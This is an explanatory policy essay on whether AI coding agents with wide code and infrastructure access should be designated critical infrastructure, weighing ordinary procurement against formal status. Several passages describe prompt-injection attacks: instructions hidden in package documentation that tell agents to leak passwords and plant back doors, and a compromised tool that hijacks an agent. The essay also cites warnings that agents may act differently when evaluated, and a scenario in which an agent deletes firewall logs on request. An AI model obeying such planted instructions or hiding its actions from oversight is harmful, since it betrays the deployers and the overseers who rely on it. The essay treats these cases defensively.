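# Should AI Agents with Wide Access to Code and Infrastructure Be Governed as Critical Infrastructure?

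## What these agents can reach and what counts as critical infrastructure

A coding agent is an AI system that follows a person's instructions in ordinary language to read, write, test or deploy software, usually over many steps. It is one kind of AI agent, a system that uses an AI model to act through software tools instead of only answering in text. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub (a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts source code for other organisations) all sell coding agents. The provider is the company that supplies an agent or the model behind it, and the deployer is the organisation that runs the agent on its own systems.

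To do useful work, a coding agent needs access to the software supply chain, which is everything used to make software and deliver it to users, including source code, third-party packages, build systems, credentials and distribution channels. One product can have that access in a great many organisations at once, so some people want governments to treat such products like a power grid or a payment system. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, went further and called on the US president to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, a status it does not have. Others think that ordinary purchasing and security practices are enough, that supervisors should monitor a few suppliers directly, as they do in finance, or that rules should apply to the developers of the underlying models. Judging these positions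 requires knowing what an agent can access and what "critical infrastructure" means in law.

### One task, from instruction to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a coding agent that customers who reset their passwords can no longer log in, and asks it to fix the fault and release the fix. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes the agent as working in a loop. The agent gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats, sometimes through dozens of actions, with the model choosing each step based on the result of the last.

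The agent begins by reading the repository, which holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. Claude Code, started in a folder on the developer's computer, can open every file in that folder and its subfolders, along with the recent version history and its own notes from earlier sessions. Before changing anything, it has seen much more than the bug, including how the shop checks passwords and which outside services it calls. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, sees less. It can access only the repository it is working in, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*.

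Perhaps the fix needs a newer password library. The agent picks a package, a bundle of code that somebody else publishes, and adds its name to the project's list of dependencies. That one-line edit makes whatever the outsiders wrote part of the shop's product. GitHub checks each new dependency against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, but no such check can catch a bad package that nobody has reported. OpenAI's approach is to limit network access. Its *Agent approvals & security* describes a cloud session of its agent Codex as having a setup phase, which can reach the network and install specified packages, and then a working phase, which runs offline unless the deployer turns on internet access.

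The agent next builds the source code into a working program and tests it, which involves running programs as well as editing text. Claude Code can run any command the developer could type, including build tools, package managers and scripts. GitHub gives its agent a separate, short-lived environment for testing. By default, it also blocks the repository's automated workflows until a person with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run.

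Some of those tests, and especially the release, may require a credential, such as a password, key or token that opens a database or cloud account. An agent that can use a credential can see and change whatever the credential opens, so its reach may extend well beyond the repository. OpenAI makes secrets available to a Codex cloud session during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. GitHub limits its agent's credentials to simple code pushes. On a developer's own machine, keeping credentials from the agent depends much more on local settings. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers normally hold elevated privileges, so a compromised assistant could move from a laptop into production, the live systems customers use.

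The last step is to release the fix. Claude Code can record the change in the version history, create a branch (a parallel copy of the code) and open a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the change into the main version. GitHub's cloud agent has to stop there. It can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who gave it the task cannot approve the request either. An agent with a deployment tool in its terminal may be able to put the fix live itself, if the deployer's rules allow it. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can reverse an edit. Anthropic acknowledges that the snapshots cannot undo changes to databases, outside services or deployments.

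### Reading, writing and running

Agents can have read, write or execute access, and the risks differ. Read access lets an agent see code, documents or secrets, and the danger is a leak. Write access lets it change them. An agent that can write but not run anything can still do harm, because the damage from a bad change may appear only later and on another machine, when somebody builds or runs the altered file. Execute access lets the agent start programs, and a program can generally do whatever the account running it can do. Broad execute access therefore tends to bring read and write access with it, even if the agent was not formally granted them.

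OpenAI's Codex shows how finely a provider can divide an agent's access. In read-only mode, the agent needs approval to edit a file, run a command or use the network. The usual preset lets it read, edit and run commands inside one working folder, but requires approval for edits elsewhere and for network access, which OpenAI treats as a separate permission. Even inside the working folder, the version history and the folder holding the agent's configuration stay read-only. Another setting, which has the word "danger" in its name, removes the sandbox (the enforced boundary around what the agent can touch). Choosing the narrowest setting that still lets the agent do its job follows the principle of least privilege, an old security rule that a user or program should have only the access its present task needs.

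Full supply-chain visibility means read access to most or all of an organisation's software supply chain, with or without the power to change it. This is broader than the access involved in any step of the password example, and an agent confined to one repository does not have it. The deployer decides which repositories and outside connections the GitHub agent can access. If the deployer enables it everywhere, separate sessions can together cover the entire code base, even though each session is limited to part of it. Whether anyone can then piece together what those sessions read depends on what the provider and the deployer log, keep and combine.

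### The model is only one part

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and notes that most policy discussion centres on the model. Replacing "environment" with the deployer's own settings makes it easier to decide who should be responsible for what, because a recognisable party then controls each part.

The model is the trained system that interprets the instruction and proposes the next step. Without tools, it can only produce text. The harness is the software around it. In Anthropic's product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. Claude Code provides file access, command execution, permission checks, memory and the agent loop. Anthropic's own usage varies. Its policy essay uses "harness" in a much narrower sense, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, so anyone drafting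 a rule would have to choose a definition.

The harness affects how well an agent performs. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, cites an early result in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on a set of programming problems by itself and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work, beating a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and the test was narrow, but the result shows that evaluators can badly misjudge a deployed agent if they test only the model. Liu concludes that regulators should recognise the harness as something to govern in its own right.

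Plug-in tools let the agent reach other systems. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which Claude Code can, for example, read design documents in Google Drive, update tickets in the project tracker Jira and pull data from the messaging service Slack. A third party may have written the tool. Liu, like Gumbley and Ryan, recommends that organisations vet these tools as they vet any other software component.

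Settings also matter, and the deployer controls them. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how an administrator can switch the agent's firewall on or off across all of an organisation's repositories. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where an automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking a person each time, though the user can choose a manual mode. So the same model may be supervised at one firm and run with nobody watching at another. A rule that applies only to the model's developer would not address that difference. A purchase contract can specify the settings, but it is a weak way to change how the developer trained the model.

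### What the law means by critical infrastructure

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The definition, in 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), *Critical infrastructures protection*, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these.

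The word "virtual" in the definition means that software can qualify as critical infrastructure. Whether it does depends on how its loss would affect the country. An agent could have access to all of a company's code, yet losing that agent might do the country little harm. Full supply-chain visibility is therefore relevant evidence about possible harm, but not a legal criterion.

The phrase "incapacity or destruction" also fits some failures better than others. If a provider's service goes down and its customers can no longer ship software, that is incapacity in the plain sense. A hijacked agent that keeps working while it inserts flaws into its customers' code is a harder case, since nothing has stopped. The flaws may later incapacitate a bank or a water utility, but then the obvious critical asset is the bank or the utility, and extending the label to the agent requires a further argument.

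Officials have struggled to apply the definition strictly. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a national database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter priority list held 1,404 assets as of May 2021, and officials placed 88 of them in the most critical class. An issue brief by Auburn (2025) argues that thirty years of broadening the term have made it less useful for setting priorities. This is a reasonable concern about adding anything new, including AI.

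### Sectors and the agencies that work with them

Presidents have used directives to set out an administrative system of 16 sectors under this definition. The Congressional Research Service matches the sectors to federal agencies as follows:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
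| Homeland Security and General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

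AI is not listed as its own sector, but the information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers, so a company that sells a coding agent arguably belongs to a designated sector today. The advocates want a separate sector for AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that coordinates the whole system, has proposed a test for creating new sectors.

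Each lead agency is a sector risk management agency. Congress wrote that role into law in a 2021 defence act, according to CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report*. GAO, the congressional audit office, says the act added risk assessment and emergency preparedness to the agencies' duties. They were formerly called sector-specific agencies, and under that title they were already the day-to-day federal contact for their sectors and helped manage incidents, according to the archived government page *Sector-Specific Agencies*.

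Critical infrastructure designation relies mostly on voluntary partnerships rather than licensing, and owners remain responsible for their own risks. Where an agency can compel a company, the power tends to come from a separate statute, such as the one that lets the Secretary of Energy issue orders to electricity operators in a declared grid emergency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported that designation would open up federal services, tools and resources to the industry. Attaching binding duties to those benefits would take further law.

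The system is also in some disorder. In March 2025 Homeland Security ended the legal framework under which companies and agencies had held confidential discussions, and in early 2026 it was still working on a replacement. CISA was not part of the AI task force that the White House set up. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA's absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

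### A sector, a company or a function

"Designate AI agents" could mean at least three different government acts. One is to designate an industry as a critical infrastructure sector, after which its members largely identify themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include model development, computing facilities, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI services. The sector would then cover both a start-up with a few hundred users and the largest provider in the market.

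Designating a company is more selective. A 2024 presidential memorandum told CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations controlling infrastructure whose failure could cause nationally significant, cascading harm. The list was meant to guide the government's attention and the risk-management requirements it applies. Under this approach, a dominant provider of coding agents might make the list while its smaller rivals did not, and officials would need evidence about that firm.

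A function is an activity the country needs, whoever performs it. CISA lists 55 national critical functions, defined by the effects of their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". That wording covers a hijacked agent that keeps running, a case the statute handles awkwardly. A functional approach would start with an activity such as producing and updating essential software, then trace which agents, people and build systems that activity relies on and what could take over if one of them failed. It may well show that no single agent is critical because substitutes exist. The Congressional Research Service says one goal of this approach is to make each component less critical, which differs from giving a component special status.

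### Three different debates

A large part of the writing on AI and critical infrastructure concerns AI used inside infrastructure that is already critical, rather than whether AI agents should themselves count as critical infrastructure. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), examines AI's growing role in energy, transport and communications. It contrasts a model failure at a bank, where a customer may get a needless fraud alert, with a control system failure at a utility, where the power may go out. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, raised the same problem when he urged chief executives to monitor AI agents in critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). The natural party to regulate here is the operator, the bank or the utility, and its existing regulator may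 already have the means to do so.

Other work uses "infrastructure" in an engineer's sense. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines "agent infrastructure" as the shared systems and protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents deal with the world. These would attribute an agent's actions to a responsible person or firm, govern its interactions with others, and detect and remedy harm. The definition leaves out the memory systems and cloud computing that an agent needs to run. In a companion essay, *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most agent infrastructure, but sees a stronger case for government involvement where many businesses rely on one AI company's agent and a single attack could hijack it in all of them. Wanting governments to support agent infrastructure does not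 commit someone to a position on whether the agents themselves are critical.

The question here is whether AI agents with wide access to code and live systems should themselves count as critical infrastructure. A bank that uses a coding agent to maintain its payment software raises this question along with others, such as how banks should use AI, but they call for different evidence. Accidents at utilities are evidence about how utilities should use AI. To show that a coding agent is itself critical, one would have to show that its failure or corruption would do national-scale damage across the organisations that use it. The focus on agents also matters for the advocates' case, because their proposed sector includes chips and data centres. A country could depend heavily on both and still find any particular coding agent easy to replace.

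## The case for ordinary procurement and security practice

Organisations have bought software with dangerous amounts of access for decades. A backup program can read every file a company owns, and a remote-management tool can run commands on every laptop. Buyers of such products rate the risk, question the supplier, sign a contract and limit what the product can access. People who favour ordinary procurement think coding agents should go through the same process, perhaps with more care than usual. They think a special legal status would add little.

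### What a buyer learns at each step

Suppose the online shop from the password example wants to buy a coding agent for all its developers. Someone on the security team first rates the risk by asking what the agent will be able to reach and what would happen if that material leaked or an attacker altered it. An agent that can see customer data and release code gets a high rating, so the shop should scrutinize the purchase closely. But the rating is based on the access planned at the time. If developers connect the agent to the payment system six months later, somebody has to notice that the rating is out of date.

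The shop then sends the provider a security questionnaire. Typical questions cover where the provider stores customers' code, how long it keeps the code, whether it trains models on it and how soon it would report a breach. The answers let the shop rule out a provider with plainly unacceptable practices. But they are self-reported, and a questionnaire designed for ordinary cloud software may not cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

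An independent attestation is better evidence because an outside auditor has examined the supplier. In a SOC 2 report, for instance, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's security controls, such as whether the supplier closes the accounts of staff who leave. But the audit usually doesn't cover the behaviour of the supplier's model, so a supplier with excellent controls could still sell an agent that obeys a malicious instruction in a web page.

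The contract makes some of the provider's answers binding. It might set a deadline for reporting incidents, bar the provider from training on the shop's code, and require notice before the provider replaces the model. It also states who pays if something goes wrong. However, suppliers commonly cap their liability at an amount that may be far below the cost of a serious breach, and a contract cannot retrieve stolen source code.

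The shop can also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components inside a product. These lists are most useful when researchers announce a flaw in a popular library, because a buyer with good lists can quickly search them for the library instead of asking every supplier. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 partner organisations helped to write, calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The list should also cover components inside other components. A supplier that leaves something out should say whether it lacks the information or is withholding it.

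CISA's minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software, also apply to AI and cloud software, but they create no new requirements. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that issuing a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the customer. The guidance also does not cover how a buyer should confirm that an SBOM is accurate and complete, a gap TechInformed highlighted in its headline, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

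A conventional component list reveals little about a model. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list for AI systems, which adds the model's version, producer, latest update and known limitations, a hash of the model file, and the outside services the system exchanges data with. The entry on data flows may be the most useful for a buyer of a coding agent, because it shows where the source code goes. The hash is less useful, because customers of a hosted model never hold the file and so cannot check it against the hash. A new version number shows that the model has changed, but not how its behaviour has changed.

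At renewal, often a year later, the shop can review which permissions developers used, what went wrong, and whether a rival now does the job with less access. Its leverage depends on being able to leave the vendor. If it has built its whole release process around one agent, it may be able to negotiate little more than the price.

### Why start with the deployer

None of these steps makes the agent safe. The better argument for ordinary procurement is that, after the purchase, the deployer decides what the agent can reach, and that decision largely determines how much damage a failure can do.

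Two companies using the same agent can face different risks from the same attack. An attacker might hide an instruction in the documentation of a public package, telling any agent that reads it to copy out passwords and add a back door. At one company, the agent runs on a senior developer's laptop, with open internet access and a key to the live cloud account. If the attack works there, the attacker may get the key and, with it, the customer database. At the other company, the agent runs in a sealed environment, with access to one repository and no network connection during the work, and a person reviews its changes before they go live. If the attack works there, it produces a suspicious change on a side branch, which the reviewer might catch or miss. Declaring the provider critical infrastructure would not by itself change the settings at either company, and only the companies know which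 of their databases matter most.

Supporters also worry that rules will become outdated. A rule written for early coding agents might well have required a person to approve every command. Claude Code's automated classifier now does most of that checking by default. That may or may not be an improvement, but a deployer can reverse the choice much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Even voluntary guidance has trouble keeping up. CISA's new SBOM elements replace a 2021 version and add ten data fields, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency's notice of the G7 list, states that the list is already expected to change. This is a good argument against writing product details into law, but a weaker one against broad duties, such as reporting serious incidents, which do not depend on how an agent works.

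Speed also matters because attackers can use similar tools to search for the same security flaws that some agents find and repair. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advised security chiefs that AI can significantly enhance cyber security but does not replace the fundamentals, and that excessive access can open new routes of attack. In July, in advice on agents used for defence, the agency said it expected the greatest benefits where organisations deploy them thoughtfully, with strong security controls (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

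That is official opinion, not a measurement of how many vulnerabilities agents fix. Still, a company that lets a confined agent propose a patch this week is better off than one that leaves a known vulnerability open while it waits for a regulator. This is an argument against licensing or approval before sale, but a much weaker one against critical-infrastructure designation, which would not delay a purchase. An agent that looks for vulnerabilities also needs careful handling even if it has read-only access, because its findings list the company's unrepaired weaknesses.

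### What the allied cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) advises organisations to address AI security "within established cyber security frameworks" rather than as a separate discipline. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. The agencies reason that AI systems run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, so these systems face many of the same threats as other IT.

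That endorses the procurement camp's method, but on much stricter conditions than its supporters might like. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether to cut back or drop a repetitive process before handing it to an agent. Taken literally, this advice rules out an agent with write access to a company's whole code base and its live systems. The agencies seem to think that existing practice is the right way to manage agents with narrow access, and that nobody should grant wide access yet. This is in tension with their own introduction, which reports that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence.

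Most of the recommended measures are familiar from other software. One of the document's invented scenarios shows why least privilege comes first. A company gives an agent broad write access to the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider who is not a privileged IT user asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow both. An agent permitted only to install patches could not have cleaned up the logs, however it interpreted the request. The agencies also recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person's approval for any request to delete them.

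In another scenario, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only once, when it switches the agent on. Other agents come to trust it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the purchasing agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments, while the audit logs look legitimate. The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, to check those permissions at every request, and to issue credentials that expire when the job ends.

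Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. The agencies recommend sandboxes, separate zones for high-risk agents, and a list of approved tools and versions, so that an agent cannot load whatever it finds. They want people to approve any action where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A deployer should give an agent little access at first, extend it as evidence accumulates, and keep a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well. A coding agent, for example, might start by writing tests in one unimportant repository. Returning to an earlier version does not undo every harm, such as the leak of a password.

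The agencies acknowledge that the field is immature. They warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, that controls designed for human staff do not always suit agents, and that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A backup program, by contrast, does the same thing in a trial as in use, so a buyer learns less from testing an agent before purchase than from testing ordinary software.

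Supporters of ordinary procurement can fairly reply that least privilege and isolation do not require the deployer to predict what the agent will do, because security engineers designed them for programs and people they could not fully trust. But this reply covers only actions that the deployer can block without making the agent useless. A coding agent has to be able to change code, so it can always change code badly. The deployer must rely on testing and human review to catch bad changes, and both can miss a subtle flaw.

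The guidance also has no legal force. A company can ignore all of it, and its customers may never know.

### Critical software in US federal procurement

The US government has a stricter form of procurement for its own use. Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, created a category called "critical software" and left the definition to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. The definition looks at what a program can do, whatever sector its user belongs to. Software qualifies if it meets any one of five criteria, or directly depends on a component that does. Here is how a coding agent fares:

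| Criterion | Does a coding agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Designed to run with elevated privilege or to manage privileges | Often. On a developer's machine the agent can use the developer's own rights, which tend to be extensive. GitHub's cloud agent, which can make only simple code pushes, is a weak case. |
| Direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources | Yes in most setups, because the agent runs commands. An agent that only reads files and suggests text is doubtful. |
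| Designed to control access to data or to operational technology (systems that run physical equipment) | Usually not. The agent uses access that other software grants. One that administers cloud permissions would qualify. |
| Performs a function critical to trust | It depends on the job. Approving releases or checking code for security flaws arguably counts. Drafting a web page does not. |
| Operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access | Plausibly, if the agent runs on the provider's servers while holding a powerful credential for the deployer's systems. |

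An agent with execute access meets the second criterion on almost any reading, and software needs to meet only one. The definition covers cloud services as well as installed programs, provided that the buyer uses them for operational purposes. So the federal government already has a category that fits coding agents, written before they were in wide use. That a description of privilege still applies counts against the claim that rules always go stale.

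The instructions for applying the category have held up less well. *Protecting Critical Software Through Enhanced Security Measures* (Young, 2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gave agencies 60 days to identify their critical software and a year to protect the first group of products. That group was standalone software on an agency's own premises, such as operating systems, web browsers and network monitors. The memorandum postponed cloud software and software development tools to later phases, whose contents CISA would decide. A hosted coding agent is both, so it can meet the definition of critical software and still fall outside the first deadlines.

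The required measures mostly concern running the software safely. NIST lists keeping an inventory, installing patches, managing configurations, logging security events and monitoring continuously. It says the measures cover agencies' use of critical software, not its development or acquisition, so an agency could follow all of them without learning how the supplier built the product.

Supplier attestations were meant to fill that gap for federal software generally, not only for critical software. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), the budget office told agencies in September 2022 to obtain a statement from each software producer that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. A standard form followed in March 2024. Producers attested to their own practices, so the statements were weaker evidence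 than an outside audit.

Vought (2026) withdrew the requirement on 23 January in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling it "unproven and burdensome" and arguing that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still choose to use the form or to write a right to request a current SBOM into their contracts. They must keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and set their own assurance policies to match their risks. Vought rescinded only the 2022 memorandum and its companion. The executive order remains in force, according to Inside Government Contracts, so the definition of critical software still stands.

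Reactions to the change were divided. A former Biden official told CyberScoop that it was the administration's "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity. Tim Amerson of GuidePoint Security, which sells security services, called it a course correction in GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Memo Rescinds Mandatory Software Security Vetting*. In the same article, Krooswyk, a former federal technology chief at the code-hosting company GitLab, expected it to speed up AI adoption across agencies.

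The attestations were probably never worth as much as their defenders implied. According to a January 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), some suppliers committed to security practices and then left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. The order demanded better proof, whereas Vought let each agency decide what proof it needs. Under Vought's approach, an agency buying a coding agent can ask sharper questions about models and permissions than those on a general form. But an agency with few security staff can also ask very little, and a supplier may now face different questions from each agency.

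### Bargaining power, later changes and outsiders

Buyers differ in their bargaining power. A federal department or a large bank can negotiate notice periods and audit rights, while a small online shop has to accept the standard terms. Supporters of ordinary procurement point out that the shop can still restrict the agent's access without anyone's permission, and that small buyers benefit when large ones force a provider to improve its product. A small buyer can also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a recognised list of components, instead of devising its own document. But improvements that a bank wins in a private contract may not extend to other customers, and restricting the agent's access won't reveal a breach inside the provider. General product law can fill some of the gap without classifying anything as critical infrastructure. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act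 requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

Changes after purchase are harder to deal with. A provider can replace the model, alter the harness or change a default setting while the contract stays the same, so the product a security team approved in January may behave differently by June. A careful deployer can negotiate advance notice, stay on a fixed version where the provider allows it, and rerun its own tests before accepting an update. This is ordinary change management, which companies already do for databases and operating systems, but it works less well for agents. The joint guidance warns that an agent may act differently even when two prompts appear identical, so a few successful test runs prove little. Delaying an update also delays its security fixes. The sensible response is to rate the risk of a major model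 change as if it were a new purchase, which takes more work than most renewal cycles allow for but requires no new law.

The most serious objection concerns people outside the contract. Suppose the shop's developers also maintain a free software package that thousands of other companies use, and their agent introduces a flaw into it. Those companies never chose the agent and have no contract with its provider. The shop has reason to spend only as much on security as its own losses justify, without counting the losses to these other companies, which economists call an externality.

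Supporters can answer that the other companies are buyers too, with their own component lists, tests and permission settings, and that anything the shop does to protect itself also protects them. Courts may also hold a careless party liable. These answers work tolerably for one flaw in one package, but much less well for common-mode failure, in which a single fault disables or corrupts many users' systems at once because they share a component. A thousand firms could each pick the same agent for good reasons, rate the risk honestly and negotiate a decent contract, and a single bad update could still reach all of them at the same time. No firm's risk rating measures that exposure, because no firm can see how many others chose the same agent, and none would be paid for choosing a different one. Spotting the concentration requires someone who can look across many deployers, which is one reason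 some people want authorities to supervise the largest suppliers directly.

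## The case for critical-infrastructure status

People who want critical-infrastructure status for AI agents start from the risk of common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many systems fail at once. Ordinary procurement handles this risk badly. They think an agent that can change the software of banks, hospitals and utilities has become part of what keeps those organisations running, and that the government should protect it as it protects a power grid.

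For agents with wide access, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI agents can read, change and run software that essential organisations depend on.
2. A tool that can corrupt or disable an essential system is about as important as the system itself.
3. A few providers supply these agents to a great many organisations, so one fault or one successful attack could hit many of them together.
4. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the agent, so neither the buyer nor the provider has enough reason to prevent it.
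5. When a product could do debilitating harm to the country, and private parties lack the reason or the means to prevent it, the government should give that product critical-infrastructure status.

It follows that the government should treat wide-access agents as critical infrastructure. This argument is narrower than the main published proposal, which covers the whole AI sector, including data centres and chips. Much of the evidence the proposal's advocates cite supports only the broader version.

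### Does a tool inherit the importance of what it can reach?

An agent that can rewrite a hospital's records system and release the changes matters because the hospital depends on that system, however little the agent itself costs. An employee with the same access could do as much damage as the agent, and the hospital would certainly vet that employee.

Without limits, though, the idea covers too much. Operating systems, backup programs and remote-management tools can all wreck an essential system, so almost every program inside a utility would count as critical infrastructure. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, already complains that under US policy "nearly anything and everything is or can be classified" as critical infrastructure, and calls the framework unfit for regulating AI. An advocate could answer that remote-management tools deserve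 the status too, which is consistent but does not help an official decide what to protect first.

Inheritance makes more sense as a matter of degree. Suppose a power company uses one coding agent for two jobs. On the public website, the agent proposes changes, an engineer reviews them, and a mistake might take a page offline for an hour. In the control software, the agent can release changes without review, and a mistake could cut off a city's power. The agent inherits much of the grid's importance when it works on the control software and almost none when it works on the website, even though the company, product and provider are the same.

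The engineer's review helps only if the engineer is paying attention. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2012 review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and the military as evidence that people oversee a task less well when an automated system offers them an answer. That research was done long before coding agents, but it is a reason not to treat human approval as a reliable safeguard.

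So the importance an agent inherits depends on the deployer's settings. This complicates the advocates' case, because it seems to support regulating the power company, which already has a regulator. The argument for including the provider rests on concentration. A provider that can push an update to hundreds of such companies has a combined reach that no single customer or its regulator can see.

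Americans for Responsible Innovation says that a handful of companies build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, from overlapping training data. It cites a NIST warning that such an "algorithmic monoculture" can make correlated failures more likely. How far the harm spreads depends on what users share. A malicious update reaches every customer who installs it, whereas a weakness in a shared model harms only customers whose settings let an attacker exploit it, which could be most of them or very few.

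To support its claim that a compromised model could spread flaws through many systems, the group cites a commentary in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, not an actual case. The closest example in its report is the Amazon Q incident of July 2025, in which an attacker got malicious instructions into the official release of a coding tool and only a syntax error kept them from running.

### The proposal to designate the whole AI sector

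The August 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation is the fullest statement of the broad version. In it, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov define the AI sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. They also include outside infrastructure built specifically for AI, so the sector would include the fibre linking two AI data centres but not an ordinary telephone exchange.

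A company that sells coding agents would fall under this definition, but Kelly and Maksimov write more about transformers, fibre routes and internet exchange points than about such agents. Their documented cases of adversaries targeting or using AI infrastructure are Iran's March 2026 attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a Chinese university's use of advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. These cases are reasons to guard buildings and control access to chips, but neither involves an agent with access to code. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar jump, from the danger that disrupted AI agents could threaten vital national functions to an emphasis on data centres' lack of a designation.

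Kelly and Maksimov want the president to designate AI as a critical-infrastructure sector in a national security memorandum, which would also assign it a lead agency. That agency would work with companies on security standards for everything from chips to delivery platforms. Officials would identify the systemically important companies, add AI to the national risk plan that goes to the president every two years, and commission intelligence assessments of threats to the sector. The lead agency could also help protect AI companies and help them grow by coordinating financing, faster permits and use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production.

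Other recommendations go beyond the memorandum. Congress would direct CISA to set up a task force that audits data centres and develops enforceable standards with AI companies. It would also fund security research through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CISA and NIST would classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, which sector uses them and how they could affect health, safety and security. Officials could use that classification to single out agents used in essential sectors, which would come close to the narrow version. But the proposed criteria don't include how much access a system has, which is the most important factor for coding agents.

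### The four-part test for new sectors

Congress ordered a review of the sector list in the 2021 defence act, and CISA responded with a test for new sectors. A candidate's assets must provide a common function to the economy, government or society. Disrupting them must have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety. Existing rules and institutions must fail to manage the risks adequately, and the candidate must stand to gain from the coordination that comes with designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI as a whole passes. Wide-access agents do better than the whole sector on some conditions and worse on others:

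| Condition | Whole AI sector | Wide-access agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Common function | Debatable. A chip factory and a chatbot do very different things. | Clear, since the agents all help to produce and maintain software. But the information technology sector already covers that function. |
| Debilitating disruption | Plausible, because many unrelated services could fail together. | Weak for an outage. Possibly strong for a hijacked agent, if "disruption" covers one. |
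| Gap in existing arrangements | Partial. Many users of AI already have regulators, but nobody oversees the sector as a whole. | Narrower, but real. A regulator for one industry can miss a fault shared across several. |
| Gain from coordination | Likely, though chipmakers and model developers need different kinds of help. | Strong. A few providers could quickly warn one another about a new attack. |

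AI services as a whole differ most from coding agents in how much disruption their loss would cause. A nationwide stoppage of AI services could affect fraud detection at banks, drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration, maintenance of the electricity grid and military targeting, all uses that Kelly and Maksimov document. If only coding agents stopped, developers would write code by hand or switch to a rival product. Slower releases and some late security patches would be harmful but far from debilitating.

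That judgement may not hold for long. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. A company that has dismissed most of the engineers who understood its code could not easily return to working without AI.

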